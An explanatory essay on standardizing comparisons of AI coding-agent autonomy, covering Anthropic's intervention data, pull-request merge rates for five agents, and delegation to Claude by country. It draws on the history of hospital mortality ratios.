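Testing whether a change in tasks explains the decline requires a share instead of a percentile, and the share of turns lasting more than 45 minutes measures much the same thing. Anthropic could calculate that share separately for hobby and work projects in February, then weight the results by early January's mix of projects. If most of the decline disappeared, the change in projects would account for most of it.

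If hobby projects kept the figure high over the holidays, then part of the earlier climb to 45 minutes also came from a change in the mix of tasks. Holiday projects cannot explain the whole climb, because it began in late September.

The evidence for the new-user explanation is mixed. Anthropic reports that rising sign-ups from around February brought more casual users to Claude.ai, and that personal use there grew from 35% of conversations in November to 42% in February. A similar influx into Claude Code would support the explanation. However, Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study*, a newsletter commentary, describes a rebound after the dip, when Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model in February. A recovery while the user base was still growing would be hard to explain by new users alone, and would suggest that the model mattered more than the smooth earlier trend implied.

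Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code telemetry with GitHub data and reports that the top 0.1% of agents run for more than an hour. Anyone with such telemetry from the same set of companies over several months could run the fixed-group test without Anthropic's data.

### Interventions among Anthropic's own staff

Interventions per session among Anthropic's employees fell 39%, from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. Over the same period, Claude's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. An influx of casual users is less likely to distort a comparison within one company, but the employees' tasks may have changed.

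Suppose, for illustration, that simple sessions need two interventions and complex ones need eight. For task mix alone to produce the drop, complex sessions would have to fall from 57% of the total to 22%. That seems unlikely, because Anthropic found that its internal transcripts had been shifting toward harder work in the preceding months. Their average complexity rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale between February and August 2025. The share that involved building new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%, and the share that involved design or planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9%.

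If the trend continued, and if harder sessions needed more interventions, as they did among Claude Code's users in general, the 39% drop understates the improvement. In the invented example, an increase in the share of complex sessions from 57% to 67% would have raised the average from 5.4 to 6.0 interventions at August's rates. The observed 3.3 would then be 45% below that. Joining the two internal series into one long decline would be a mistake, because they evidently count different things. The transcripts from August 2025 averaged 4.1 human turns, while the other study reports 5.4 interventions for the same month.

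Anthropic has most of the data needed to settle this question. It had Claude sort the internal sessions into four categories of complexity to find the success rate on the hardest tasks. If Anthropic published the number of sessions and the average number of interventions in each category for August and December, anyone could apply direct standardization. It could do so without exposing any conversation. In a pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic has already shared aggregated results while keeping the raw data on its own servers.

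The number of interventions per completed task would also be useful. If an employee splits one project among five parallel sessions and intervenes just as often in total, the average per session falls by four-fifths.

A randomized trial avoids most of these difficulties, because random assignment gives both groups roughly the same mix of tasks. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that detects when a coding agent is going wrong and corrects it. In a live A/B test, engineers whose agents had the system intervened 4.2% less often per session than the control group (p = 0.014). That is about a tenth of the drop that Anthropic reported among its staff, but the researchers can attribute it to a single change in the software.

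## Pull requests from five coding agents: direct standardization on public data

Direct standardization requires counts and rates for each type of task, which Anthropic has not published. Public data from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, provide them for a different outcome, whether a pull request is merged. A pull request is a set of edits that an agent or a person proposes to a project. The project's maintainers either merge it into the code or close it.

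*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) contains 932,791 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) had opened by August 1, 2025. A GPT model labeled 33,596 of these requests by purpose, using conventional labels such as "feat" for a new feature, "fix" for a bug fix and "docs" for documentation. The labeled requests come from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars.

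### Merging as a stand-in for autonomy

The share of requests that maintainers merge is a loose proxy for autonomy, because a person may have guided the agent to the merge. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 364 merged requests and found that in 15.4% of them a reviewer had given feedback that the agent acted on or had added code themselves. This happened in 29 of Copilot's 49 merged requests, 25 of Devin's 107 and one of Codex's 167. Rejection is also a poor sign of failure. Only 35.7% of the 353 rejected requests they read showed a clear failure by the agent. Maintainers had closed many of the others as duplicates, as abandoned work, or for no visible reason.

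Multiplying each agent's merge rate in that dataset by its share of merges without visible help gives a rough measure closer to autonomy than the merge rate alone. The result is about 70% for Codex, 37 to 41% for Devin and 13 to 24% for Copilot, depending on how one counts ambiguous cases. Copilot had a higher merge rate than Devin (59% against 54%), so the choice of outcome alone reverses their order.

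Even this stricter rate misses any help that people gave before the pull request was opened. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) note in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* that Copilot can open a draft request by itself, while Codex opens one only after a person approves. Codex's merge rate may therefore exclude the kind of poor attempts that lower Copilot's. The median merged Codex request in their sample took half a minute to merge, which suggests that any review had usually happened elsewhere.

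Records of human review have similar gaps. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined repositories that receive requests from both agents and people. It found a recorded review on 71% of the agents' requests, but 58% of those had been reviewed only by other agents. People therefore left a recorded review on about 30% of the agents' requests, though they may have looked at others without leaving a record. People's own requests are also merged without human review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the average project merges 34.5% of agents' requests and 30.5% of people's this way.

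Because of these weaknesses, a merge rate cannot be treated as an autonomy rate. The data are still useful for testing the method because anyone can check the arithmetic.

### Crude and standardized merge rates

*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) reports the number of labeled requests and the merge rate for each agent and task type, but does not standardize the rates. The last two columns below are a new calculation from the paper's tables. Like the paper's analysis, the calculation leaves out the rare types "revert" and "other", which together have 47 requests. The standard mix is the pooled mix of the remaining 33,549 requests: 43% features, 24% fixes, 12% documentation, 7% tests, 7% refactoring and 7% five smaller types combined.

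| Agent | Requests | Features | Fixes | Crude merge rate | Standardized merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,787 | 46% | 20% | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| Cursor | 1,532 | 40% | 27% | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 54% | 25% | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Devin | 4,818 | 40% | 26% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| Copilot | 4,953 | 34% | 40% | 43.0% | 42.8% |

Claude Code has no "style" requests, so its standardized rate uses the other nine types, with their weights scaled up to sum to 1. Rahman and colleagues rounded each rate to a whole percentage, so the standardized rates could be off by up to half a percentage point.

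Standardizing changes no agent's merge rate by more than about half a percentage point, and the ranking stays the same. One reason is that the task mixes differ mainly in task types with similar merge rates. Fixes make up 40% of Copilot's requests and 20% of Codex's, but Copilot's merge rate is 42% on fixes and 38% on features, and Codex's is 82% and 81%, so replacing features with fixes barely changes either agent's overall rate. Documentation has a much higher merge rate than features for both agents, but it makes up a similar share of their requests (12% for Codex and 9% for Copilot). If Codex had Copilot's task mix, its merge rate would be 82.6%.

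The gaps between the agents are also large. On feature tasks, Codex leads Copilot by 43 percentage points. Codex's lowest rate on any task type, 68% on performance improvements, is higher than Copilot's highest, 63% on continuous integration (the automated building and testing of code). Codex would therefore have the higher overall rate whatever mix of tasks each agent had.

### Newer merge rates

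These figures describe the agents as they were in 2025, and the order has since changed. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) used a later release of AIDev with 71,677 requests up to October 2025. Codex still leads at 82.9%, followed by Claude Code at 65.4%, Google's Jules at 58.1%, Devin at 55.1%, Cursor at 52.4% and Copilot at 50.8%. Cursor has dropped from second place among five agents to fifth among six. The later release covers more than twice as many repositories, so the drop may reflect different projects as much as any change in Cursor.

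This release no longer includes task labels, so nobody can repeat the standardization on it directly. Yu, Liu and Zhang inferred each pull request's task type from its title, and 30% of requests ended up as "other".

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) reports merge rates as of June 2026 of 91.5% for Claude Code, 87.1% for Codex, 80.5% for Copilot, 66.4% for Cursor and 61.3% for Devin. It also tracked human review of 230 merged requests from May and June, all in repositories that belong to an organization or have at least ten stars. No person other than the author had reviewed 44.3% of them. The share with a human reviewer ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor, but each share has a wide margin of error because the 230 requests are spread over six agents. Amplifying warns that a high merge rate with little review means the agent is merging its own work. Claude Code's 91.5%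 could therefore reflect greater autonomy, laxer checking, or both. Amplifying does not break its rates down by task, so the effect of task mix on the 2026 ranking is unknown.

### Choosing the standard mix

Codex supplied 65% of the pull requests, so the pooled mix is mostly Codex's own and not neutral. The table below compares the pooled mix with two alternatives. The equal weights come from the "Average" row that Rahman and colleagues published, which counts rare task types as much as common ones.

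| Agent | Pooled mix | Copilot's mix | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.8% | 82.6% | 83% |
| Cursor | 64.7% | 65.5% | 67% |
| Claude Code | 59.5% | 59.5% | 66% |
| Devin | 53.4% | 51.3% | 55% |
| Copilot | 42.8% | 43.0% | 45% |

Weighting task types equally raises Claude Code's merge rate by almost 7 points, to 66%, and nearly closes its gap with Cursor. Much of that rise comes from task types with few pull requests. Five of Claude Code's nine types have 14 or fewer requests each, 36 in total, but together they receive five-ninths of the weight. Features and fixes, with 365 requests, receive two-ninths. Maintainers merged seven of the eight "build" requests, and leaving out that type lowers the average to 63%.

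An equal-weight average can suit someone who wants an agent that handles every kind of job, but the result depends on how finely the labels divide the work. Splitting documentation into user guides and code comments would make it count twice, even if the requests stayed the same.

### Sparse categories

Claude Code had only three pull requests for performance improvements, and maintainers merged two. If they had merged one fewer, its equal-weight average would have fallen by 3.7 percentage points and its crude rate by 0.2.

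Most small categories have little effect on the standardized rates because they are rare for every agent and so get little weight in the pooled mix. Tests are an exception, because Claude Code had only six test requests, but Codex's 2,029 raise the weight of tests in the pooled mix to 7%. If one more of those six had been merged, Claude Code's standardized rate would be 1.2 points higher. If the requests are independent, the six test requests add more to the margin of error on that rate than Claude Code's 250 feature requests do.

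Claude Code trails Cursor by 6.1 points on the crude rates, with a margin of error of about 5.1. After standardization it trails by 5.2 points with a margin of 5.7, so chance could explain the whole gap. The true margins are wider, because requests to the same repository tend to have similar outcomes.

To handle sparse categories, Pinna and colleagues excluded any comparison in which either agent had fewer than ten requests and flagged rates based on fewer than 20. Applying the ten-request rule here removes four of Claude Code's task types and leaves five that it shares with Cursor. Using the pooled mix of those five as the standard gives rates of 59.2% for Claude Code and 64.8% for Cursor. The result is close to the earlier one and no longer depends on six tests, but it doesn't measure how either agent performs on the excluded task types.

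### A filter that changed the order

Pinna and colleagues started from the same 33,596 pull requests and kept the 7,156 that were closed, came from a project with a permissive license, and had a review or comment from someone other than the creator. This filter affects the merge rates far more than task mix does.

| Agent | Crude merge rate, nearly all requests | Share of requests kept | Crude merge rate, filtered requests |
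|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.8% | 9% | 77.9% |
| Cursor | 65.1% | 37% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 30% | 71.9% |
| Devin | 53.7% | 47% | 61.6% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 44% | 68.0% |

Codex's lead over Copilot shrinks from 40 points to 10, and Copilot overtakes Devin. Rahman and colleagues found that 98.2% of Codex's requests had no review comments, which helps explain why the filter keeps so few of them. The filter also removes requests that were still open, which otherwise count as not merged, and drafts nobody had looked at. Copilot's rate probably rises so much because it had many of these.

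Copilot's lead over Devin also depends on the period compared. The data on Devin begin in December 2024, five months before those on Copilot, and Devin's merge rate was rising. In the 11 weeks with data on all five agents, Devin and Copilot both have a merge rate of 68.0%.

In the filtered sample, maintainers accepted 82.1% of documentation requests and 66.1% of new features. Pinna and colleagues call task type a dominant factor and say that its effect exceeds the typical difference between agents. Among nearly all requests, however, the difference between agents seems larger. Codex's rates span 24 points across task types, from 68% to 92%, while the five agents' rates on features alone span 43 points.

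Yu, Liu and Zhang also found task type to be a weak predictor of merges. They measured their model's accuracy as the probability that it ranks a merged request above an unmerged one. Scrambling the task types lowered that probability by 0.005, while scrambling the repository's earlier activity lowered it by 0.071. Their title-based labels are crude, which would make task type look less important than it is.

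Pinna and colleagues report that Devin had a higher acceptance rate than Codex on tests, 64.7% against 59.6%, despite trailing by 16 points overall. A lead in one category is not Simpson's paradox, and Codex's overall lead is no surprise given that it led by 83.0% to 45.6% on fixes. A team that used agents only for fixes and tests would get a higher overall rate from Devin only if tests made up more than 88% of the work.

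Devin's lead on test-writing may not be real either. Pinna and colleagues ran 64 comparisons, of which six were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and none of the six concerned test-writing. When nearly all requests are included, Codex leads on test-writing by 84% to 50%.

Task mix could also affect trends in this sample. Devin's acceptance rate rose by 0.77 points a week, from roughly 60% to 80%, while features grew by 9.8 points as a share of its work. Pinna and colleagues suggest that the rise may understate Devin's improvement, because features are harder. Whether it does depends on which tasks the features replaced. In the larger dataset, Devin's merge rate is 54% on features, 71% on documentation and 43% on fixes. Replacing documentation with features would have lowered its overall rate, and replacing fixes would have raised it. Either effect would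 be less than two points, compared with a rise of about 20.

### Variation within a label

Standardizing by task type treats every "fix" as the same kind of job, whether it means correcting a misspelled variable or tracking down a fault that appears only under heavy load. If one agent receives mostly easy fixes, its rate on fixes will be higher for that reason alone, and its standardized rate will still be distorted.

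Suppose every agent gets 90% of easy fixes and 50% of hard ones merged. An agent whose fixes are 80% easy would have a merge rate of 82%, and one whose fixes are 30% easy would have a rate of 62%, a 20-point gap between equally good agents. Codex and Devin are 39 points apart on fixes. Under the same assumptions, nearly all of Codex's fixes would have to be easy and nearly all of Devin's hard to produce that gap. Differences in difficulty among fixes could plausibly explain part of Codex's lead, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

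There is evidence that the agents receive different jobs. In the sample collected by Popescu and colleagues, the median Claude Code pull request changed 376 lines, compared with about 60 for requests from people, and Codex's requests were smaller than those of the other agents. Size is an imperfect guide to difficulty, but an analyst could add it as a second category, for example by separating fixes under 50 lines from longer ones.

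Another option is to label the subject of the work more finely. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) used an algorithm to group 9,428 agent pull requests by topic into 24 kinds of task. The merge rate was usually above 80% for dependency updates and typo corrections, but fell to 60% or below in at least one period for work that connects a program to a language model. User-interface changes were in between. A single label for all new features would combine the interface work with much of the language-model work.

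With 24 topics, however, Claude Code's 459 requests would average only 19 per topic, below the level at which Pinna and colleagues flag a rate as unreliable. The topic labels also contain errors. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues checked 100 requests by hand and found that 87 had the right topic.

### Differences between repositories

Projects vary in how readily they accept changes, and the agents work in different projects. Popescu and colleagues found that 75% of Codex's pull requests went to repositories with no stars, compared with 52% of Claude Code's and 41% of people's. Only 2.4% of Codex's went to repositories with 100 stars or more. The merge rates from AIDev's labeled requests therefore cover only a small and unusual part of how people use Codex.

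Mazloomzadeh and colleagues adjusted merge rates for the repository, using pull requests to popular Python projects up to November 2025. They fitted a statistical model with a separate baseline for each repository and used it to estimate each agent's merge rate in an average repository. Each agent's crude rate below comes from their counts for repositories with at least two pull requests from that agent.

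| Agent | Crude merge rate | Merge rate adjusted for repository |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 90.7% | 73.5% |
| Claude Code | 79.1% | 84.3% |
| Copilot | 70.3% | 59.6% |
| Cursor | 54.5% | 63.9% |
| Devin | 37.7% | 43.0% |

Adjusting for repository moves Claude Code ahead of Codex and Cursor ahead of Copilot, but neither lead is statistically significant (p = 0.178 and p = 0.951, respectively). A likely reason for the first change is that many of Codex's pull requests went to projects that merge nearly everything. Adjusting for repository evidently matters more than adjusting for task type did.

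A larger study shows the same effect in a comparison between agents and people. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 114,134 merged requests in 391 Java repositories. Across all repositories pooled, 60.1% of requests involving an agent changed test code, compared with 59.4% of the others. For requests of the same size in a typical repository, the figures were 55.0% and 45.8%. People used agents more in projects that rarely change their tests, so pooling hid the difference. The share of requests that changed test code was higher for those involving agents in 272 repositories and lower in 114.

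### The search for a full reversal

No published comparison of these agents appears to document a full reversal, and the tables from Rahman and colleagues contain none. In four of the ten possible pairs of agents, one agent leads in every type of task that both handled, and the same agent also leads overall. In the other six pairs, neither agent leads in every type. The changes of order that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found are the closest to a reversal, but they come from repositories, not tasks. They also describe an average over repositories, so the agent that leads on average need not lead in every repository.

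In AIDev, the comparison between autonomous and co-authored pull requests does nearly reverse when it is made within each agent. In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided the 33,596 requests by whether any commit (a saved set of edits) had a line naming a co-author, and treated those without one as purely autonomous. Across all agents, maintainers merged 79.8% of the autonomous requests and 53.8% of the co-authored ones, which makes human involvement look harmful. Within most agents, though, they merged co-authored requests at a higher rate than autonomous ones.

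| Agent | Share co-authored | Merge rate, co-authored | Merge rate, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Copilot | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% |
| Devin | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% |
| Cursor | 69.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Code | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.1% |

Co-authored requests have an overall merge rate 26 points below that of autonomous ones because Codex has a high merge rate, supplies most of the requests and almost never names a co-author. Direct standardization works here with agents in place of task types. Weighting both groups by the pooled mix of agents gives merge rates of 69.6% for co-authored requests and 61.2% for autonomous ones, a lead of 8 points for co-authored requests. They also lead within every agent except Codex. Codex receives 65% of the weight, although only about 260 of its requests had a co-author.

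The 8-point lead is not a good measure of the effect of human help either. More than half of Copilot's 528 autonomous requests were drafts with titles marking them as work in progress, and maintainers would not be expected to merge those. When Yu and colleagues compared requests within the same repository, Devin's 33.5-point gap shrank to 1.6 points. Copilot's fell to 4.8 points when they also excluded requests with a single commit, though only 38 autonomous requests remained. The co-author line is also an unreliable sign of human help, because Codex and Claude Code often name themselves in it.

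## Delegation to Claude across countries: indirect standardization in use

The pull-request data covered only five agents and ten types of task, yet some categories held fewer than ten requests. Comparing how people use Claude across countries involves more than 100 countries and thousands of tasks. Few countries have a reliable rate of their own for most of those tasks, which rules out direct standardization at that level of detail. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) instead borrowed from the indirect method to examine whether people in countries that use Claude heavily also delegate more to it.

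The data are a random sample of one million Claude.ai conversations from August 4 to 11, 2025, each located by IP address. Claude matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations and the work they involve, and classified how each user worked with it. A conversation counts as automated if the user hands over a task with minimal back-and-forth, or mainly relays results so that Claude can carry on. It counts as augmented if the user asks for explanations, works on a draft with Claude or asks for feedback. Overall, 49% of conversations were automated and 47% augmented.

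A user can delegate a whole task to Claude and still leave it little to decide. Anthropic gives the example of asking for a paragraph in French.

Task mix varies a good deal between countries. Coding makes up over half of use in India and about a third globally. If people delegate coding more readily than other work, India will have a higher automation share even if its users delegate each task as readily as users elsewhere.

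### The expected automation share

For each country, Appel and colleagues calculated the automation share it would have if its users delegated each task as often as users worldwide:

expected automation share = sum over all tasks of (task's share of the country's use × global automation rate for that task)

Multiplying this figure by the country's number of conversations gives the expected total used in indirect standardization. Tasks replace age groups, and global automation rates replace China's death rates.

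Suppose, with invented figures, that users worldwide delegate 60% of coding conversations and 45% of all others. A country where a third of conversations are coding would be expected to delegate 50% of its conversations, and one where 60% are coding would be expected to delegate 54%. If the second country actually delegates 57%, its observed-to-expected ratio is 57 ÷ 54, or 1.06.

Appel and colleagues used a regression instead of this ratio. They fitted a line that predicts each country's actual automation share from its expected share, then kept the residual, the part of the actual share that the line doesn't predict. They did the same for usage per person and compared the two sets of residuals, to see whether countries that use Claude more than their task mix predicts also delegate more than it predicts. The slope between the residuals is the same as the slope for usage in a single regression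 that predicts the actual automation share from both usage and the expected share.

The ratio compares a country's actual share directly with its expected share, while the regression uses the data to estimate how much the actual share changes with the expected share. In the invented example, the country with 57% is three points above its expected share of 54%. But suppose the regression line passes through 50% for both shares and rises two points for every one-point rise in the expected share. The line then predicts 58% for this country, so its residual is minus one point.

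Which answer is better depends on why the line is so steep. People in countries that do a lot of coding may delegate more on every task, for reasons unrelated to coding. The regression would then remove a real difference in behavior as if it came from task mix. Random error in the expected shares instead flattens the line, which leaves part of the effect of task mix in the residuals.

The expected share also compresses thousands of tasks into one number. Two countries can have the same expected share even if one does a lot of coding and the other a lot of translation, and the regression treats their task mixes as equivalent.

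### Less delegation where usage is higher

The Anthropic AI Usage Index measures usage per person by dividing a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. Israel has the highest index, at 7.0. The United States is at 3.62 and India at 0.27.

After adjustment for task mix, each additional point on the index is associated with an automation share about 3.1 percentage points lower (p < 0.001). Usage accounts for 39% of the variation in automation that task mix does not explain. The chart labels 111 countries, all with at least 200 conversations in the sample. With that many countries, the 95% interval for this decrease is roughly 2.4 to 3.8 points.

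India and the United States are 3.35 index points apart. If both had the same expected share, the line would put the American automation share about 10 percentage points below the Indian one, a large difference when the overall share is 49%.

In its summary of the report, Anthropic (2025) overstates how much automation falls as usage rises, associating a 1% increase in usage with a roughly 3% reduction in automation. The American usage index is about 13 times India's, equivalent to about 260 successive 1% increases. A 3% reduction at each step would leave the United States with almost no automation. On the slope in the chart, a 1% increase from an index of 1.00 goes with a fall in automation of only 0.03 percentage points.

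Task mix may have had little to do with the result. Across countries, usage per person explains less than 1% of the variation in coding's share of use, despite India's heavy use of Claude for coding. Office and administrative work is the only one of the four largest occupational groups whose share has a statistically significant relationship to usage per person, and even there usage explains only 9% of the variation. Adjusting for these broad groups alone would probably have changed the slope very little. The adjustment by detailed task may have changed it more, but Appel and colleagues chart only the adjusted relationship, so readers can't see how much the slope moved.

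The suggested explanations are cultural and economic differences, or a tendency among each country's early adopters to automate more. Anthropic's later finding that long-standing users are less likely to delegate counts against the early-adopter explanation, but it isn't decisive, because a new user can still be an early adopter in a country where hardly anyone uses Claude.

### Later evidence

In January 2026 Anthropic published a second comparison of countries, based on a million conversations from November 13 to 20, 2025. High-usage countries again had lower automation shares, and their users also gave Claude less say in decisions. But Anthropic did not repeat the adjustment for task mix, so the second comparison confirms the direction of the earlier result but not its size. Across US states, usage had no significant relationship with either measure. Anthropic suggests that incomes and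 uses may vary too little within the United States for a relationship to appear.

Patterns between countries can also fail to hold within them. In the same data, Claude succeeded less often in countries where users' prompts reflected more years of schooling. Among US states, it succeeded more often where prompts reflected more schooling, though this relationship disappeared once Anthropic controlled for other characteristics of use. The country comparison is therefore poor evidence that a person who starts using Claude more will delegate less.

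Abusive traffic can also distort these comparisons. In the August data, Utah had an unusually high share of directive conversations, and a notable part of its traffic looked like coordinated abuse. Appel and colleagues checked that this did not drive their results. In January, Anthropic excluded Wyoming and the Seychelles because so much of their traffic was abusive. A few scripted accounts could considerably raise a small country's automation share, and adjusting for task mix would not remove most of that increase.

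### Identical products with different ratios

The indirect method has a more basic weakness. In a constructed example, products C and D both finish 95% of edits and 30% of refactors without intervention. The reference rates, perhaps from an industry survey, are 90% for edits and 50% for refactors.

| | Product C | Product D |
|---|---|---|
| Edits as a share of sessions | 90% | 30% |
| Crude autonomy rate | 88.5% | 49.5% |
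| Expected at reference rates | 86.0% | 62.0% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| Directly standardized rate (60% edits) | 69% | 69% |

Products C and D perform equally on each type of task. Both beat the reference by 5 points on edits and fall 20 points short on refactors. Yet their indirect ratios make C look slightly better than the reference and D much worse. C's sessions are mostly edits, so its ratio mainly reflects its lead on edits, while D's mainly reflects its shortfall on refactors.

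Each ratio is correct as a comparison with the reference. An agent with the reference rates would finish 62% of D's sessions alone, and D finishes 49.5%. It is a mistake, though, to divide one ratio by the other and conclude that C is 29% better than D. Direct standardization avoids this error because it applies the same weights to both products.

Evans, Seaton and Manktelow (2013), in *Quantifying the Potential Bias when Directly Comparing Standardised Mortality Ratios*, ran a similar test with real patients. They modelled death rates among babies born at 24 to 31 weeks at one of 11 British neonatal units, then applied those rates to the babies at each of the other units. This gave every unit the same underlying mortality, so any difference between their standardised mortality ratios had to come from the babies they treated. The researchers chose neonatal care because units provide different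 levels of care and therefore treat different kinds of patients.

A regression like the one for countries doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If every product had the same rates as C and D, they would all lie on one line and the residuals would be zero. But if most products performed close to the reference, the fitted line would be close to "actual equals expected", with C about 2.5 points above it and D 12.5 points below.

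The distortion in the country comparison is probably smaller than the main result. Suppose that, in the earlier invented example, two countries both delegate coding 5 points more often than the world does, and everything else 5 points less often. The country with 60% coding would be 1 point above its expected share, and the one with a third coding would be 1.7 points below. This would create a false gap of 2.7 points, whereas the line predicts a gap of 10 points between India and the United States. The distortion would be larger if the countries' task mixes differed more, or if their rates were further from the global ones.

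### Hospital mortality ratios

Much of the practical experience with indirect ratios comes from hospitals. In England, the Dr Foster Unit at Imperial College London developed a widely used ratio of observed to expected deaths, multiplied by 100. A model estimates expected deaths from factors such as each patient's diagnosis, other illnesses and whether the admission was an emergency.

Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues (2009) tested this method at four hospitals in the West Midlands in *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios*. The hospitals' ratios ranged from 88 to 140, so the lowest had 12% fewer deaths than expected and the highest had 40% more. *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance* calls treating such a range as a measure of the quality of care the "case-mix adjustment fallacy", because the difference that remains after adjustment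 also reflects everything the model left out.

A second problem, the "constant risk fallacy", can make an adjusted comparison more biased than the crude one. It arises when a risk factor doesn't carry the same risk everywhere. In the article's example, if diabetes is more dangerous for patients in Glasgow than in Four Oaks, a model that uses the average risk will predict too few deaths among diabetics in Glasgow and too many in Four Oaks. Glasgow's hospital will then look worse than it is.

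Mohammed and colleagues looked for this by checking whether each factor in the Dr Foster model had the same relationship with mortality at all four hospitals. The relationship clearly differed for comorbidity, emergency admission, primary diagnosis and the number of emergency admissions in the previous year. They found credible evidence that differences in coding and admission practices caused the variation for the first two. Medindia's *Method Used To Monitor Quality Of Hospital Care Is Flawed* reports that they concluded both factors were unsafe to use in the adjustment.

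Comorbidity shows how this happens. Hospitals learn about it from the codes their staff enter, and some staff record far more than others. Three listed illnesses may describe a fairly healthy patient at a hospital that records every minor condition, and a gravely ill one elsewhere. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* cites evidence that at some hospitals a greater burden of recorded illness was associated with a lower risk of death. Differences in recording explain this far more easily than medical causes do.

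Task labels for AI conversations can hide differences in the work, as the label "fix" can for pull requests. Anthropic points out that "debugging" in O*NET can mean fixing a small error in one function or reworking an entire codebase. The automation share is essentially unrelated to how much schooling a prompt reflects, which is somewhat reassuring, but that finding comes from comparing tasks with each other, so it doesn't cover differences within a single label such as debugging.

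The unit being counted can also vary. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* examines whether an admission means the same thing at every hospital, given that some readmit patients more readily. Conversations with Claude vary similarly. A user who splits a report into ten short requests replaces one conversation that is probably augmented with ten that are probably directive.

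### Changing the ratio by changing the labels

The expected total depends on how people classify cases, so a group can change its ratio just by relabeling them. Suppose product D finishes 495 of its 1,000 sessions alone, against an expected 620. If the company relabels 200 of the product's 300 edits as refactors, the expected total falls to 540 and the ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.92.

Direct standardization does not protect against this. The relabeled edits are easy, so they raise D's apparent rate on refactors from 30% to 44%, which raises its directly standardized rate from 69% to about 75%.

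A hospital's ratio can also worsen without a rise in deaths. Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, examined an English hospital trust whose ratio had jumped from 99 to 118 in a year. They plotted observed and expected deaths separately and found that observed deaths had been stable, so expected deaths must have fallen by about 16%. Expected deaths can fall because patients are less ill or because staff record fewer of their illnesses. A hospital in this position therefore needs to check its coding before it looks for failures in its care.

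Across England, by contrast, the national Dr Foster ratio fell from 115 in 2002 to 67 in 2011. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* notes doubts about whether such ratios are closely related to the quality of care, so the fall may not reflect an equally large improvement in care. If hospitals record more comorbidity, for example, expected deaths rise and the ratio falls even when care stays the same. This can happen without manipulation, and more thorough records are good in themselves. But a hospital under pressure over its ratio has a reason to record more, and readers can't tell from the ratio alone whether improvements in coding were honest or strategic.

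Coding may have only a modest effect on comparisons between hospitals. The same article cites a finding that leaving out comorbidity, the factor critics distrust most, changed the ratio by more than 5 points at only 16% of trusts. Five points is also small compared with the range among the four West Midlands hospitals, from 88 to 140.

In Anthropic's country data, no country can gain by relabeling, because Claude applies the same set of labels to every conversation. The choice of labeling model still affects the automation share. When Appel and colleagues classified the August conversations with an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the share was 45% instead of 49%. The published share also fell by 4 points between August and November, when Anthropic also switched to a newer labeling model. The choice of model matters less when comparing countries in a single month, unless the model labels conversations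 in some languages differently from others.

The risk is greater when vendors label their own sessions, because a vendor that reports an autonomy rate adjusted for difficulty benefits from classifying easy tasks as hard. A buyer could guard against this by having one outside party label a random sample of sessions from each vendor, without knowing which product they came from.

### Sparse categories and the case for the indirect method

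Despite these faults, the indirect method is still used, largely because direct standardization often can't be. *Direct risk standardisation* examined 146 English hospitals and found that every one had no patients in some combinations of characteristics. The weights that conventional direct standardization could use often added up to less than 0.8, so more than a fifth of the standard mix was missing. The researchers scaled the remaining weights up to sum to 1, as in the calculation for Claude Code's pull requests. This gives each hospital a slightly different standard mix, which weakens the main advantage of the direct method.

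The paper's model-based method, which estimates a risk for each patient, avoids the empty categories and gave quite different results from the conventional direct method. Two of the eight hospitals with the worst mortality by the conventional method were not among the worst 40 by the new one. But the new method's results were very close to those of England's Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator, which is an indirect ratio. In these data, then, empty categories distorted the comparison more than the theoretical flaw in comparing indirect ratios did. The hospitals' patient mixes were presumably more alike than those of C and D.

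Data for countries are much sparser within each category than data for hospitals. To protect privacy, Anthropic removes combinations of country and task with fewer than 15 conversations. In a country with 200 conversations, at most 13 of the more than 3,000 tasks on Claude.ai can pass this filter. The automation rate for a task with 15 conversations would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. A directly standardized rate for such a country would therefore be almost meaningless.

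The indirect method requires only the country's task shares and its overall automation share, which can be estimated to within about 7 points from 200 conversations. But if Anthropic calculated the expected shares after filtering out small combinations, a small country's expected share would depend on a handful of common tasks.

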